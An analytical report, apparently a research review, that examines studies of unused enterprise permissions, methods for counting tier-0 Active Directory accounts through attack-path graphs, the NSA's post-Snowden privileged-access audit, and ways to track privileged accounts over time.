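The 9 percent may also understate how much access goes unused. Oso's example of the measure is a customer database with 500 sales opportunities, of which "users" open ten, giving 2 percent. If Oso calculated the 9 percent this way, a record counts as touched once anyone opens it. Suppose 100 workers can each open the same 1,000 records, and each opens one that nobody else does. Together they touch 10 percent of the records, but each worker touches only 0.1 percent of what she could open. The 0.1 percent is the better measure of how much unneeded data a stolen login would expose.

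Two of the study's other figures seem to contradict the 4 percent figure for total use. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers took any action during the 90 days, and those who did used 17 percent of their permissions. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) combines these figures, saying that the 4 percent who log in use 17 percent of what they have. Multiplying the two percentages gives total use of 0.7 percent.

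The figures can all be right if the "4 in 100" describes a typical application and the 4 percent covers all applications together. Suppose a company has five applications with equal numbers of permissions, and every worker has access to all five. In each of the first four, 4 percent of workers are active. Everyone uses the fifth, which might be a document system. On average, workers are active in applications that hold 23.2 percent of their permissions (the average of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 100). If they use 17 percent of those, they use 3.9 percent of the total.

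This is only one way to reconcile the figures. Neither company's web page explains how it averaged them, and Oso refers readers to its full report for the methodology. Someone may instead have changed "4 percent of workers" to "4 percent of permissions" by mistake. If so, the true unused share would be above 99 percent. For a company that has already deleted its idle accounts, the better comparison is the 83 percent that active users left unused.

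Cyera also writes that 13 percent of the workforce can reach regulated data and 31 percent can modify or delete "it", but people can't modify data they can't reach. In Oso's version, the 31 percent refers to sensitive data, presumably a wider category that includes regulated data.

Microsoft published figures on permission use in 2021 and Unit 42 did so in 2022, so this study was not the first on the subject. Oso nevertheless calls it, to its knowledge, the first research on how people exercise permissions in production, and Cyera calls it the first empirical study of the subject. Oso also says that similar analyses from large infrastructure providers would be valuable, but Microsoft, one of the largest, had already published three. The study might still be the first to cover the applications that office staff use, since the earlier reports dealt with cloud infrastructure.

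Oso acknowledges that its sample consists of companies that already take security seriously enough to buy tools for it. These companies may have less surplus access than others because they work to reduce it, or more because a bad surplus led them to buy the tools.

The practical advice goes further than the data. Cyera writes that companies can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing", but a 90-day record can't rule out that somebody will need the access next quarter. Both companies also warn that AI agents will use the dormant permissions if the agents inherit workers' accounts. An agent running under a worker's login would hold the same permissions, but the study measured people, and Oso labels its comparison with agents as illustrative.

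### Serverless programs on GitHub

The main academic evidence comes from program code. In *Overprivilege Analysis of Security Policies in Serverless Cloud Applications*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) examined 789 open-source AWS applications containing 1,293 functions, or individual programs. They work at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, and aren't selling a product, though they promote the analysis tool they built. The tool compares the permissions each application's policy grants with those it finds the code needs, so there is no observation window.

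In one study, researchers found that 47.7 percent of applications had more permissions than they needed. This figure may be too low, because it leaves 52.3 percent without excess permissions, while elsewhere in the paper only 26.1 percent have permissions that closely match their needs. One possible explanation is that the tool couldn't find any calls to cloud services in some applications, and so had nothing to compare their permissions with.

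The size of the surplus depends heavily on which average is used. The introduction gives a mean of 418.75 permissions granted per application and 1.55 needed, while the results section gives 683.37 and 2.40. The introduction's figures may be means per function from an earlier run, since dividing the paper's totals by the number of functions instead of applications gives about 416 and 1.5. The medians are far lower, at nine granted and one needed.

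Wildcards account for the difference between the averages and the medians. The 184 applications with a wildcard in their list of actions had an average of 2,878 permissions each, and the other 605 had about 15. Those 184 applications held 98 percent of all the permissions in the study, so the overall result, that developers could remove 99.65 percent of the permissions, mostly describes them. In applications without wildcards, the tool would remove 62 percent.

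The researchers' counting method can also inflate the surplus. In one case study, a photo-management application has 18 functions that share a policy of 29 permissions. The researchers count each granted permission once per function, for a total of 522. The tool identifies 22 of the 29 as necessary, and the researchers count those only once for the whole application, so they report a reduction from 522 to 22, or 95.8 percent. But the tool's new policy still grants all 22 to every function, so each function goes from 29 permissions to 22, a reduction of 24 percent. If the researchers calculated the averages for the full sample the same way, those are too high as well.

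The comparison between policy types has a similar weakness. According to the introduction, applications with a separate policy for each function had 3.60 times as many permissions as they needed, and applications with one shared policy had 95.94 times as many. According to the results section, 41 percent of permissions were removable with separate policies and 74 percent with shared ones, or about 1.7 and 3.8 times as many as needed. Separate policies had less excess on both measures, but the difference is about 27-fold in the introduction and roughly twofold in the results. Only 52 applications relied entirely on separate policies, and developers who write them may be more careful in other ways too.

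Public code may also be a poor guide to large firms. The researchers started from GitHub projects labeled "serverless" that had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks). Popular projects of this kind include teaching material, and the case studies include a standard starter template and a Twitter clone. Developers of such projects have good reason to write a broad policy that works on the first try. The code also doesn't show whether anyone runs the application, and a policy grants nothing until somebody deploys it.

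Of 2,244 AWS applications in suitable programming languages, only 886 had a policy in the code for any of their functions. Large firms may well manage permissions centrally, outside the application's code, and the sample would miss applications built that way. Reviewers at these firms may reject wildcards that a hobbyist would leave in. But large firms also have many more services and years of old roles, so their surplus of permissions could be larger or smaller than the surplus found on GitHub.

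### Why the percentages don't give a benchmark

The table shows the studies that measured the use of permissions or the need for them.

| Study | Sample | What the result counts | Window | Result | Authors' interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | Over 150 organizations | Identities using under 5% of their permissions | Not given | Over 90% | Sells a permissions tool |
| Unit 42, 2022 | 680,000 identities, 200 organizations | Identities with any excessive permission | 60 days | 99% | Parent sells cloud security |
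| Microsoft, 2023 | Over 500 risk assessments | Permissions unused | 90 days for inactivity, otherwise not given | 99% | Sells a permissions tool |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 209 million identities of customers | Permissions unused | 90 days for inactivity, otherwise not given | 98% | Sells a permissions tool |
| Oso and Cyera, 2026 | 2.4 million workers | Permissions unused, by action | 90 days | 96% | Sell agent controls and data security |
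| Sonrai Security | Enterprise clouds | Identities not using their sensitive permissions | 90 days | 92% | Sells permission blocking |
| Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026 | 789 public applications | Permissions the code doesn't need | None | 99.65% | University researchers |

A single company can produce most of these results. In the earlier example of 100 accounts with 100 permissions each, forty accounts use ten permissions each and sixty are idle. Microsoft's 2021 method gives 60 percent, the share of accounts that use less than 5 percent of their permissions. Unit 42's method gives 100 percent, because every account has at least one permission it doesn't use. The share of permissions that are unused is 96 percent across all accounts and 90 percent across active ones. A manager could therefore make the company look better or worse than the industry by choosing which published number to compare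 it with.

Sampling bias adds to the problem, and outsiders can't correct for it. Vendors study organizations that have bought their software or are considering it. Some came because their permissions were in a bad state, and others have already spent a year cleaning up. Vendors are also more likely to publish a finding of 96 percent than one of 40 percent. Pooling customers' data makes the bias worse, since one enormous customer can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones, and Microsoft doesn't disclose how many organizations its 209 million identities belong to.

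Even so, bias is unlikely to account for the whole surplus. Studies found it in logs and program code, and in cloud infrastructure and office applications, and some of that work came from researchers with no product to sell. The surplus also remains large under more conservative measures, at 83 percent for active office workers and 62 percent for serverless applications without wildcards. Most accounts in organizations like these probably use only a small part of their access in any given quarter.

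The studies provide much weaker evidence on how much of that access a company could safely remove, because only the serverless study tried to measure what access was needed, and it didn't cover human users. They also can't show whether the surplus is growing, which would take repeated measurements of the same organizations. None of them reports separate results for AI developers, so a developer that finds 90 percent of its permissions unused can't conclude that it is doing better than average. It can only compare that figure with its own from last quarter, if it counted the same accounts in the same way.

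## Counting tier-0 accounts

An organization with 50,000 accounts may have only a few dozen in tier 0. These accounts hardly affect the organization's share of unused permissions, so an analyst has to count them separately. In Active Directory, the Microsoft system that most large companies use to manage accounts and computers, the main administrators' group is Domain Admins. Its member list is not a complete count because it leaves out people who can add themselves to the group or take over a member's account.

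### Twelve, 26 or 51 administrators

Suppose a company's administrators' group has twelve accounts as direct members. It also contains a second group, "server operations", whose fourteen other accounts inherit its rights. One of the fourteen belongs to Priya. When she was a junior technician, somebody gave the help desk the right to reset her password, and nobody withdrew it after her promotion. Any of the 25 people on the help desk can therefore reset her password, log in as Priya and run the company's directory.

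| Counting rule | Accounts added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Direct members only | 12 | 12 |
| Also members of nested groups | 14 | 26 |
| Also anyone who can take over a member | 25 | 51 |

An administrator sees 12 accounts on the screen, but 26 accounts can manage the directory without taking over another account. A thief who stole any one of 51 logins could gain control of the company. The tier-0 count is based on effective access, so it is 51.

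An analyst can reach that number in four steps:

1. Name the assets that control identity. These include the domain controllers, the servers that store the directory and check logins. Schroder and Park (2025), in *Securing Sideways*, also place the systems and accounts that manage those servers in tier 0, so an administrator's own laptop may belong there. A company that uses Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory, has to add its most powerful role, Global Administrator.
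2. List the direct holders of control over those assets, including software accounts and anyone with eligible access.
3. Expand nested groups until only accounts remain, and count each account once, even if it belongs to several groups.
4. Add everyone who can take over a holder or change the grants, then do the same for the accounts just added. If a contractor can reset the password of someone on the help desk, the contractor counts too.

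The last step takes the most work because there are many ways to take over an account. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) lists the rights to reset a password, add members to a group, edit an account and change the permissions on it. Microsoft points out that a group's owner controls its membership and so, indirectly, who gets its role. The owner therefore counts even if they are not a member.

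The analyst also has to check that each route works. If Priya's login requires a code from her phone, a new password isn't enough, so the help desk counts only if it can also replace the phone registration. Writing the reason next to each name helps because the remedies differ. The company can deal with all 25 help-desk accounts by withdrawing one right, but each of the twelve direct members needs a separate decision.

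Schroder and Park recommend that each administrator have a separate account for each tier. Only the tier-0 account should appear in the count, and if the administrator's everyday account also appears, the separation has failed.

### Tracing control through a graph

Step four searches a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. The nodes are accounts, groups and machines, and an arrow from A to B means whoever controls A can gain control of B. In the example, arrows lead from each help-desk worker to the help-desk group, from that group to Priya, from Priya to server operations, and from server operations to the administrators' group. An account belongs in the count if a path of arrows leads from it to tier 0.

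A program can find these accounts by working backwards. It starts with the set of tier-0 assets, R₀, and repeatedly adds every node that has an arrow into the set:

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {v : v → w for some w in Rₖ}

The process stops when a round adds nothing. If R₀ is the administrators' group, the first round finds its 12 direct member accounts and the server operations group. The second finds the 14 accounts in that group, the third finds the help-desk group, and the fourth finds the help-desk group's 25 members. The total number of accounts after each round is 12, 26, 26 and 51.

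In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) used a graph like this to study what they named the identity snowball attack. An intruder takes over one machine and uses the identity of whoever is logged in there to take over other machines where that person is an administrator. The intruder then repeats the process with users logged in to the new machines. The attack doesn't need a flaw in the login system, because computers normally act on behalf of the people logged in to them.

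The data came from one unnamed organization over eight and a half days in March 2007. The graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups, connected by about 4.5 million arrows representing logins, group memberships and administrator rights over machines. The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those where someone had logged in. Starting from 981 of them, an intruder could have reached more than 1,000 others.

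The Heat-ray program looks for small sets of arrows whose removal would split the graph into separate parts. It proposes removals to an administrator, learns from the answers which kinds are acceptable, and proposes more. After ten rounds, 41 of 1,000 starting machines still led to more than 1,000 others, a reduction of 96 percent. The first round brought the number down to 453 with 78 changes. Nine of those changes removed administrator rights from very large groups, and the other 69 secured automated scripts that had been logging in to many machines with powerful accounts.

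Over the ten rounds, reviewers accepted 1,745 of 9,000 proposals in less than three hours. (The paper's breakdown by type adds up to 2,217 changes, perhaps because one proposal could lead to several.) The researchers also tried simpler rules, such as taking administrator rights away from the 167 groups that combined many members with many machines, which left more than 500 of 1,000 starting machines dangerous. Restricting powerful accounts to one machine each left more than 770, and doing both left more than 240. Judging groups and accounts one at a time evidently misses many dangerous paths.

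The 96 percent figure comes from a calculation on the graph. It assumes that the organization could make every accepted change without disrupting work, which the researchers judged by guidelines they had developed with its IT staff. The study counts how many machines an intruder can reach, because the researchers considered the loss of thousands of ordinary desktops unacceptable too. It doesn't set tier 0 as a target, so its results can't be used to determine how many accounts had a path there.

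### What BloodHound made routine

The Heat-ray graph depended on three data-collection systems that had taken the organization several person-years to build, so few companies could have repeated the exercise. That changed in 2016 with the release of BloodHound, which attackers and administrators can use to map a directory and find the shortest path from a chosen account to Domain Admin, according to *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022). The paper credits the Heat-ray paper with motivating the tool. Before BloodHound, attackers relied on experience and rules of thumb and hoped to reach Domain Admin by chance.

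The security company SpecterOps makes BloodHound and sells a commercial edition. According to its *2025 State of Attack Path Management* (2025), the first version covered only Active Directory and a limited number of relationships. Later versions added the certificate service, Entra ID and routes between the cloud and a company's own network.

Some of these routes are easy to overlook. For example, a person may lack the general right to edit Priya's account but still be able to write to the field that holds her login keys. He can then add his own key and log in as her without her password. A tool that records only broad rights would not count him, so a software update could raise the tier-0 count even if nobody's access has changed. Every count should therefore name the tool and version that produced it.

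### Holders, paths and links

The same cleanup can affect three measures very differently: direct holders, accounts with a path, and links worth removing. For example, the company could take two idle accounts off the direct list or withdraw the help desk's right to reset Priya's password.

| Measure | Before | After removing two idle members | After withdrawing the reset right |
|---|---|---|---|
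| Direct holders | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Accounts with a path to tier 0 | 51 | 49 | 26 |
| Links to remove to cut off the help desk | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A manager who tracked only direct holders would prefer removing the two idle members to withdrawing the reset right, even though withdrawing the right would cut off more than twelve times as many accounts. The direct count is still useful because anyone can check it in a minute and it covers the accounts that can do damage without further steps.

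The count of accounts with a path doesn't reflect how hard each path is to follow. Someone who needs one password reset counts the same as someone who would have to take over six machines in a row without being noticed. The count can also stay the same while security improves. If the help desk could also add members to server operations, the total would stay at 51 until the company removed both that right and the reset right.

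The company can start with the links that carry the most paths. If it removed server operations from the administrators' group, the fourteen members of server operations and the 25 help-desk staff who reach tier 0 through Priya would lose their path, 39 accounts in total. The fourteen may need their rights, but the help desk can probably manage without being able to reset Priya's password. Ngo notes that some links can't be removed because daily operations depend on them, and suggests placing decoys along the remaining paths to catch intruders.

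If a company could remove any link, a standard calculation called minimum cut would find the fewest links it must remove to separate ordinary accounts from tier 0. In practice, staff have time to remove only some of them. In an example from Guo and colleagues, an administrator who needs an hour per link can remove eight in an eight-hour day. They proved that choosing the best set under such a limit is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, though their own method handled artificial networks with tens of thousands of nodes.

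The number of links to remove is a poor measure of exposure by itself, because a single link might be the only route for one contractor or for 20,000 employees.

### Sessions and controls outside the directory

Login sessions make the path count change from hour to hour. Schroder and Park describe a help-desk administrator who logs in to an employee's laptop to install software. Windows stores her credentials on the laptop by default, and an intruder who controls the laptop can collect them.

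Suppose 300 technicians can administer the company's laptops, and none of them is among the 51. If Priya logs in to one of the laptops to fix a printer problem, every technician gains a path to tier 0 through that laptop, and the count rises to 351. It falls back to 51 once her session and stored credentials are gone, so an analyst who collects data when few administrators are logged in may miss the higher count. The increase can be much larger. SpecterOps has found organizations where every user in the directory was an administrator on every workstation, sometimes for years. There, a single workstation login by a tier-0 administrator gives every user a path to tier 0.

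Dunagan and colleagues treated every login in their observation period as permanent, reasoning that people keep returning to the same machines. Because this could exaggerate the danger, they also tested the opposite assumption, that no login recurs and that credentials disappear immediately after each one. Even then, across 100 randomly chosen starting machines, the median intruder could take over more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days. A sensible practice is to combine all sessions over a stated period, such as a week, and to report the tier-0 count both with and without those sessions.

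Other routes lie partly outside the directory. In July 2024, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in ESXi, VMware's software for running many virtual servers on one physical machine. ESXi hosts connected to Active Directory gave full control to members of any group named "ESX Admins". Someone with permission to create groups could make a group with that name, join it and take over the hosts. If the domain controllers ran on those hosts, the attacker could copy the directory's database and use it to take over the whole directory.

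Before he created the group, an analyst had no node to trace. SpecterOps saw several companies where the group did exist and ordinary logged-in users had a path to it. VMware fixed the flaw in version 8 of ESXi but offered only a workaround for version 7. To find routes like this, an analyst has to learn who can control the machines the directory runs on by asking the people who run the virtual servers, backups and device-management software.

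### Official ceilings

Most official limits apply to Global Administrators in Entra ID. Microsoft recommends having fewer than five. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sets a range of two to eight, and its *BOD 25-01* (2024) made that range binding on federal civilian agencies from June 20, 2025. Tenable's *5.26 Ensure fewer than 5 users have global administrator assignment* also recommends at least two, so that work can continue when one is unavailable.

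CISA allows more assignments than Microsoft, partly to leave room for emergency accounts. Microsoft recommends two such accounts with the role permanently assigned, but its warning appears at five assignments. If the emergency accounts count towards the five, a company can give the role to only two other accounts without triggering the warning.

CISA also specifies that agencies count each user once, whether the role comes directly or through a group, and include both active and eligible assignments. In the example, this rule gives 26 because the help desk holds no administrator role. An agency could therefore stay within the limit of eight even if hundreds of people could take over one of those accounts. The limit also covers only users, so an application with equally strong permissions doesn't count.

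A second CISA rule is meant to move administrators into narrower roles. The number of Global Administrators must not exceed the number of users with other highly privileged roles. An agency with six Global Administrators and four users in those other roles fails. It would pass if it gave those roles to two more people, even though that would raise its total of highly privileged users from ten to twelve.

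Microsoft advises fewer than ten assignments of privileged roles, but sources disagree about which roles are privileged. CISA lists eight as highly privileged, while a Microsoft login policy applies the same label to fourteen, including Helpdesk Administrator, which CISA leaves out. TrustedSec's *Managing Privileged Roles in Microsoft Entra ID* combined several such lists into a set of 33 roles, and no single list included them all.

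These ceilings are the same for a firm with 50 employees as for one with 100,000. Microsoft bases its advice on its own experience and that of its customers. Exceeding a ceiling is a good reason to investigate, but staying within one is weak evidence that few accounts can reach tier 0.

### Counts from real organizations

There appears to be no published, representative distribution of tier-0 counts, so nobody can say whether 51 is high or low for a company of a given size. Secrecy is part of the reason. Dunagan and colleagues analyzed only one organization in detail because the data could show attackers how to break in, and Guo and colleagues used only artificial networks because companies consider data on real ones sensitive.

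The available figures come mainly from vendors and measure different things. Ngo cites a SpecterOps finding that about 70 percent of users in the networks it surveyed had at least one path to tier 0. Cyber Defense Magazine also reports 70 percent from SpecterOps sampling, but there it is the share of IT environments that had linked ordinary office accounts to tier-0 cloud roles such as Global Administrator. A single badly assigned account would be enough to count an environment in that share, so the magazine's figure can't be used to confirm the figure for users.

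SpecterOps' *Trends in Identity APM 2026* (2026) cites research by Entro Labs, another vendor, which found that over 5.5 percent of non-human identities (software accounts) on AWS were full administrators. In some organizations, the share was as high as 18 percent. Neither percentage includes other accounts that could take over an administrator account.

Many companies may not have the data for a path count. In a survey that SpecterOps (2026) commissioned from the research firm Omdia, only 35 percent of organizations said they had fully implemented a tool for managing attack paths, up from 21 percent in 2025. The figures are self-reported, and SpecterOps sells such a tool.

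## Tracking privileged accounts over time

*Tracking Privileged Accounts in Windows Environments* (Mertens, 2015) describes a customer whose security team repeatedly reviewed its domain administrators and cut them to the strict minimum, but each time the number soon climbed again. A single count can't reveal this cycle, because a company with 40 administrators today could have had 20 or 60 last year. To see the trend, an analyst needs dated counts that follow the same counting rule and a record of every account added or removed between them.

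### Snapshots, grants and removals

A snapshot lists every account in the count at a stated date and hour. The analyst should save the account names and the total, along with the group memberships and rights she used to calculate the total. Suppose a company counts 51 accounts with a path to tier 0 in January, and in April a new version of its mapping tool detects a kind of path that the old version missed. If she still has the January data, she can run the new version on it and find that January's count should have been, say, 58. Otherwise she has to treat April as the start of a new series. Some access systems show only who has access today, so she can't retrieve past data from them later.

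The rule for counting privileged accounts has to stay the same from one snapshot to the next, including how it treats nested groups, eligible accounts, software and login sessions. A fixed threshold can miss growth that a series of snapshots would show. Microsoft's Active Directory risk assessment flags any privileged group with 20 or more members, according to one of the company's engineers, so a group could grow from 8 members to 19 without being flagged.

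Between snapshots, the analyst records additions and removals separately. The three numbers have to agree:

count at the end = count at the start + additions − removals

If the count falls from 51 to 47, the company may have removed four accounts and added none, or removed thirteen and added nine. In the second case, reviewers are removing access, but new grants of tier-0 access offset most of their work. Comparing the count with the log of additions and removals also reveals gaps in the records. If the log shows nine additions and eleven removals, the count should be 49, so two accounts were removed without being logged.

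Each log entry needs a reason, such as a new hire, a departure or a review, and a link to the decision behind it. When somebody gave the help desk the right to reset Priya's password, that one decision added 25 accounts to the count. Without the reason and the link, an analyst would look for a separate mistake behind each addition.

Much of this log can come from automatic alerts. A commenter on Mertens's post worked for an organization that monitored membership changes in all of its roughly 2,500 Active Directory groups. The number of alerts became unmanageable only when someone created a new group and added 500 people to it. Monitoring just the well-known groups is riskier, because a domain administrator can create a group with a harmless-sounding name, give it nearly all of his own rights, and add anyone to it.

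### Why a purge fades

Suppose a company grants tier-0 access to three new accounts a month, and 5 percent of the existing accounts lose it each month because people leave or change jobs. If Nₜ is the count after t months, then

Nₜ₊₁ = 0.95 Nₜ + 3

At 60 accounts, the 5 percent that leave are exactly three, so the count stays at 60. From any other starting point N₀, it moves towards 60:

Nₜ = 60 + (N₀ − 60) × 0.95ᵗ

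If the company purges the list down to 20 accounts, it loses one and gains three in the next month. The count rises to about 38 after a year and 48 after two, and the purge loses half its effect in about thirteen and a half months.

| Action | At the start | After one year | After two years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Purge to 20 | 20 | 38 | 48 | 60 |
| Cut grants from three a month to one | 60 | 42 | 32 | 20 |
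| Raise monthly removals from 5% to 15% | 60 | 26 | 21 | 20 |
| Purge to 20 and raise removals to 15% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The count settles at the number of grants per month multiplied by the average number of months an account keeps its access. With three grants a month and 5 percent of accounts removed each month, the average is 20 months and the count settles at 60. The purge changes neither the grant rate nor the average, but an expiry date can shorten the average. If every grant lasted six months and nobody renewed, the company would have 18 accounts.

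An analyst with a year of records can estimate where her company's number of privileged accounts is heading, which the current count alone doesn't show. Suppose the number rose from 34 to 46 over the year, with 36 grants and 24 removals. That is three grants a month and, with about 40 accounts on average, a monthly removal rate of 5 percent. If those rates hold, the number will level off at about 60, where removals would also average three a month.

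Real counts are less regular. After a purge, the remaining accounts probably belong to people who need them, so they may leave the list more slowly than 5 percent a month. Some people will also have lost access they needed and will ask for it back within weeks. Both effects make the count recover faster than the formula predicts. In a growing company, the number of grants may rise every year, and then the count never settles. If grants arrive at random and each account has an independent 5 percent chance of removal each month, the standard deviation is about 8 (the square root of 60). The count would then be below 52 or above 68 roughly a third of the time even with no change of policy, so a fall from 60 to 55 is weak evidence of a real change.

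Keeping records of privileged accounts doesn't by itself reduce their number. Mertens's customer already audited the creation and removal of these accounts, and the number still went up.

### The NSA after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had copied from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency responded with 40 measures that it called Secure-the-Net. One was to reduce the number of privileged users, who have more access than normal work requires. Another was to reduce the number of data transfer agents, who are allowed to move data on and off the agency's systems with removable media such as thumb drives. In June 2015 the NSA told the intelligence committees of Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures.

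Congress required the inspector general of the Department of Defense (DoD) to check the National Security Agency's (NSA's) Secure-the-Net initiatives. The auditors picked seven measures that concerned privileged access, visited four sites and issued a secret report in August 2016, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2016). The *New York Times* sued for the report and published a redacted version in June 2017, according to *New York Times Publishes Declassified Report on Post-Snowden Reforms* (Kahn, 2017).

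Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. In June 2013 it gave the Director of National Intelligence's office a number, which NSA officials said came from a manually kept spreadsheet. The NSA no longer had the spreadsheet when the auditors asked for it. Despite repeated requests, officials could not document how many privileged users there were before or after the purge, or how many had lost their access.

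The deputy chief information officer told the DoD Office of Inspector General that the NSA had "arbitrarily removed" privileged access from a certain number of users and made them apply by email, with a justification, to get it back. These users applied from July to September 2013, but the NSA recorded the reduction as complete in July. The remaining privileged users did not have to reapply.

The auditors accepted that this exercise had finally given the agency a baseline, but objected that the NSA used it to report a reduction rather than as the starting point for one. If an agency guesses that it has 1,000 privileged users, makes every user reapply and approves 800, it can announce a 20 percent cut. But if it actually started with 700, it has added 100. Without the old list, nobody can tell whether the number fell or rose.

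After that the number went up. The auditors' timeline, which ran from June 2013 to May 2016, showed a "continued and consistent increase" once enrollment had begun. They had to piece the figures together from emails that happened to contain statistics, the earliest from March 2014. Some of the early increase could have come from people regaining access they needed, but that seems unlikely to explain growth that lasted for years.

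The same audit found that the NSA had removed privileged access from system administrators who didn't need it. The two findings are compatible because an agency can remove many accounts and still end up with more if it grants new ones faster.

The count of data transfer agents went wrong in nearly the same way. The NSA also kept that list by hand, and the file became corrupted in the months before the leak. Officials then estimated the number and admitted that they couldn't substantiate it. In January 2014 the agency made everyone who wanted the role apply for it. By March it had fewer applications than its estimate of the number of agents, so it declared the reduction complete. The deputy chief information officer conceded that the exercise was meant to overhaul the approval process and vet the agents, not to reduce their number.

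The auditors reported that the number of approved agents then rose steadily for the next twelve months, but this finding is a little less solid than it looks. Their table has figures for March 2014, September 2014 and March 2015, each described in a note as a "cumulative total". If that means all approvals to date, without subtracting people who gave up the role, the figure could never have fallen. The auditors also relied on emails here, because the system that handled the applications couldn't produce a report for earlier periods.

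The published version can't answer the question because all of these counts are redacted. The public knows that the number of privileged users rose, but not by how much. A later report by the DoD Office of Inspector General, *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), also covers the NSA's defenses, but almost all of it is redacted.

The NSA agreed with the recommendations, though the auditors thought several of its answers left out specifics, including how it would make approvals consistent. Its chief information officer called the progress since 2013 "a good news story" and pointed out that the agency's needs shift daily with world events. He also asked the auditors to reword a sentence about his deputy, who had repeatedly told them that the NSA was "more concerned with taking an action than assessing specific risks". He preferred to call the approach tactical and reactionary, given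 the urgency. The auditors agreed with that description but kept the sentence. The Washington Free Beacon reported that when the report came out, an NSA spokeswoman welcomed its observations and said the agency had never stopped strengthening its controls.

The leak of about 1.5 million documents gave the NSA good reason to remove access quickly, but urgency is a weaker excuse for not recording a baseline first. Although the NSA had no reliable list of privileged users to copy, it could still have counted them in each system before removing their access.

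### What other organizations have published

No published series appears to track an organization's tier-0 counts over several years. Microsoft's successive reports on permission use don't provide such a series because they covered different customers each time.

The closest evidence of a trend at a named company is an allegation about Twitter by Peiter Zatko, its former head of security, who filed whistleblower complaints with Congress in 2022. According to the *Twitter Whistleblower Revelations Excerpts*, 46 percent of full-time staff had privileged access to production (live) systems and data at the beginning of 2021, and 51 percent had it by the last quarter. CNN (2022) reported that Zatko had tried to restrict access to the live platform after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6 because he feared that an employee who sympathized with the attackers might manipulate the service.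 A Twitter spokesperson responded that security and privacy had long been priorities across the company, according to IAPP's *Whistleblower disclosures allege Twitter cybersecurity issues* (2022).

The two Twitter figures come from one side of a dispute and are too few to form a series, and production access is a much wider category than tier 0. The figures still illustrate why a series should include counts as well as percentages. Zatko noted that Twitter's staff was growing at the same time. If it grew from 6,000 to 7,000, for example, a rise from 46 to 51 percent would mean that the number of people with access grew from 2,760 to 3,570, an increase of 29 percent.

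Okta (2024), which sells login systems, published counts of "super admins", the holders of the top role in its service. The median was six at customers with 500 to 999 employees and fifteen at those with 100,000 or more. A quarter of all super admins had done no administrative work in the previous 45 days. Okta notes that some should be idle, because companies keep accounts for emergencies. The data compare companies of different sizes in a single year, so they don't show whether the number at any one company is rising. They also include only direct holders of the role, not people who could take over a holder's account.

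### Software accounts that come and go

*Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) provides the most detailed public record of how access changes over time. It covers workload identities at every level of privilege, using about 100 snapshots taken over roughly a year in one large Azure tenant, which is one organization's own part of Microsoft's cloud. Some 11,000 workload identities had at least one role at the first snapshot, and another 20,000 appeared later, for a total of about 31,000 distinct identities.

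The 31,000 includes every identity that appeared in any snapshot, even one that existed for only a week, so it doesn't show that the number of identities nearly tripled. Parisel also counts old identities that became active again among the 20,000. The paper gives no total for the last snapshot and no number of removals, so the count could have risen, fallen or stayed level. For it to stay at 11,000, about 15 percent of the identities would have had to disappear each month, which is fast but possible where automated systems create and delete accounts.

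Parisel grouped identities that held exactly the same roles at the same level of the organization's hierarchy. Almost all the new identities with a long enough record (about 12,000) joined a group that already contained some of the original identities, and most did so in their first snapshot. This suggests that new accounts mostly come from existing templates. If so, the organization could reduce the access of thousands of future accounts by editing the templates, which would be much less work than reviewing each account.

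Parisel also looked for accounts whose permissions changed and later returned to where they started. For example, a deployment program's account might normally have the Reader role, which only lets it view things. Before each release, someone makes it an Owner, which gives it full control. Afterwards, it drops to Contributor, which still lets it make changes, and some weeks later to Reader. Parisel calls this cycle a ratchet because the account goes directly from Reader to Owner but not directly back. A cycle in which every step has a direct reverse is an oscillator, and an account whose permissions never change is a monolith.

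Infrequent snapshots can miss circuits of this kind. If the deployment program is an Owner for one week in the middle of each month, a snapshot on the first of the month will never count it as a powerful account. Parisel's solution is to rate each account by the most powerful set of roles in its circuit. A log of grants would also catch the program, because the log has an entry for every promotion.

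In the largest group of related permission sets, with about 1,200 identities, Parisel found 132 stable ratchets. The name and the paper's phrase "irreversible escalation" make these sound worse than they may be. The definition requires only that one step has no direct reverse, and that step can lower an account's risk as easily as raise it. Parisel gives five ratchets in a smaller group the code 1/30, which factors into 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/5. In the paper's key, each factor stands for a one-way step that left the account's risk score unchanged, so those five accounts moved in a loop through equally risky permission sets without escalating.

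The evidence that ratchets last is also weaker than it appears. Parisel reports that the strongest ones showed up in 18 of 21 "independent" observation windows of different lengths. But all the windows end on the same date, so each window contains all the shorter ones, and a pattern from the final weeks can show up in many of them. Parisel acknowledges that the predictive test was checked against answers drawn from the same data it used, that the one tenant studied may not resemble others, and that nobody has tested whether ratchets lead to security incidents.

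### Exposure time

An administrator who has access all year and one who has it for an hour each add one to a count of privileged accounts. Exposure time is the sum of the time each account holds access. Six administrators with standing access for a 30-day month have 6 × 720 = 4,320 account-hours. If the company instead makes them eligible to activate the role, and each does so five times for two hours each time, the total falls to 60 account-hours.

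Exposure time falls by almost 99 percent, but the same six people can still activate the access at any time. Companies should therefore report exposure time alongside the number of people with standing or eligible access. They need to calculate exposure time from activation logs because monthly snapshots would miss nearly all of the two-hour sessions.

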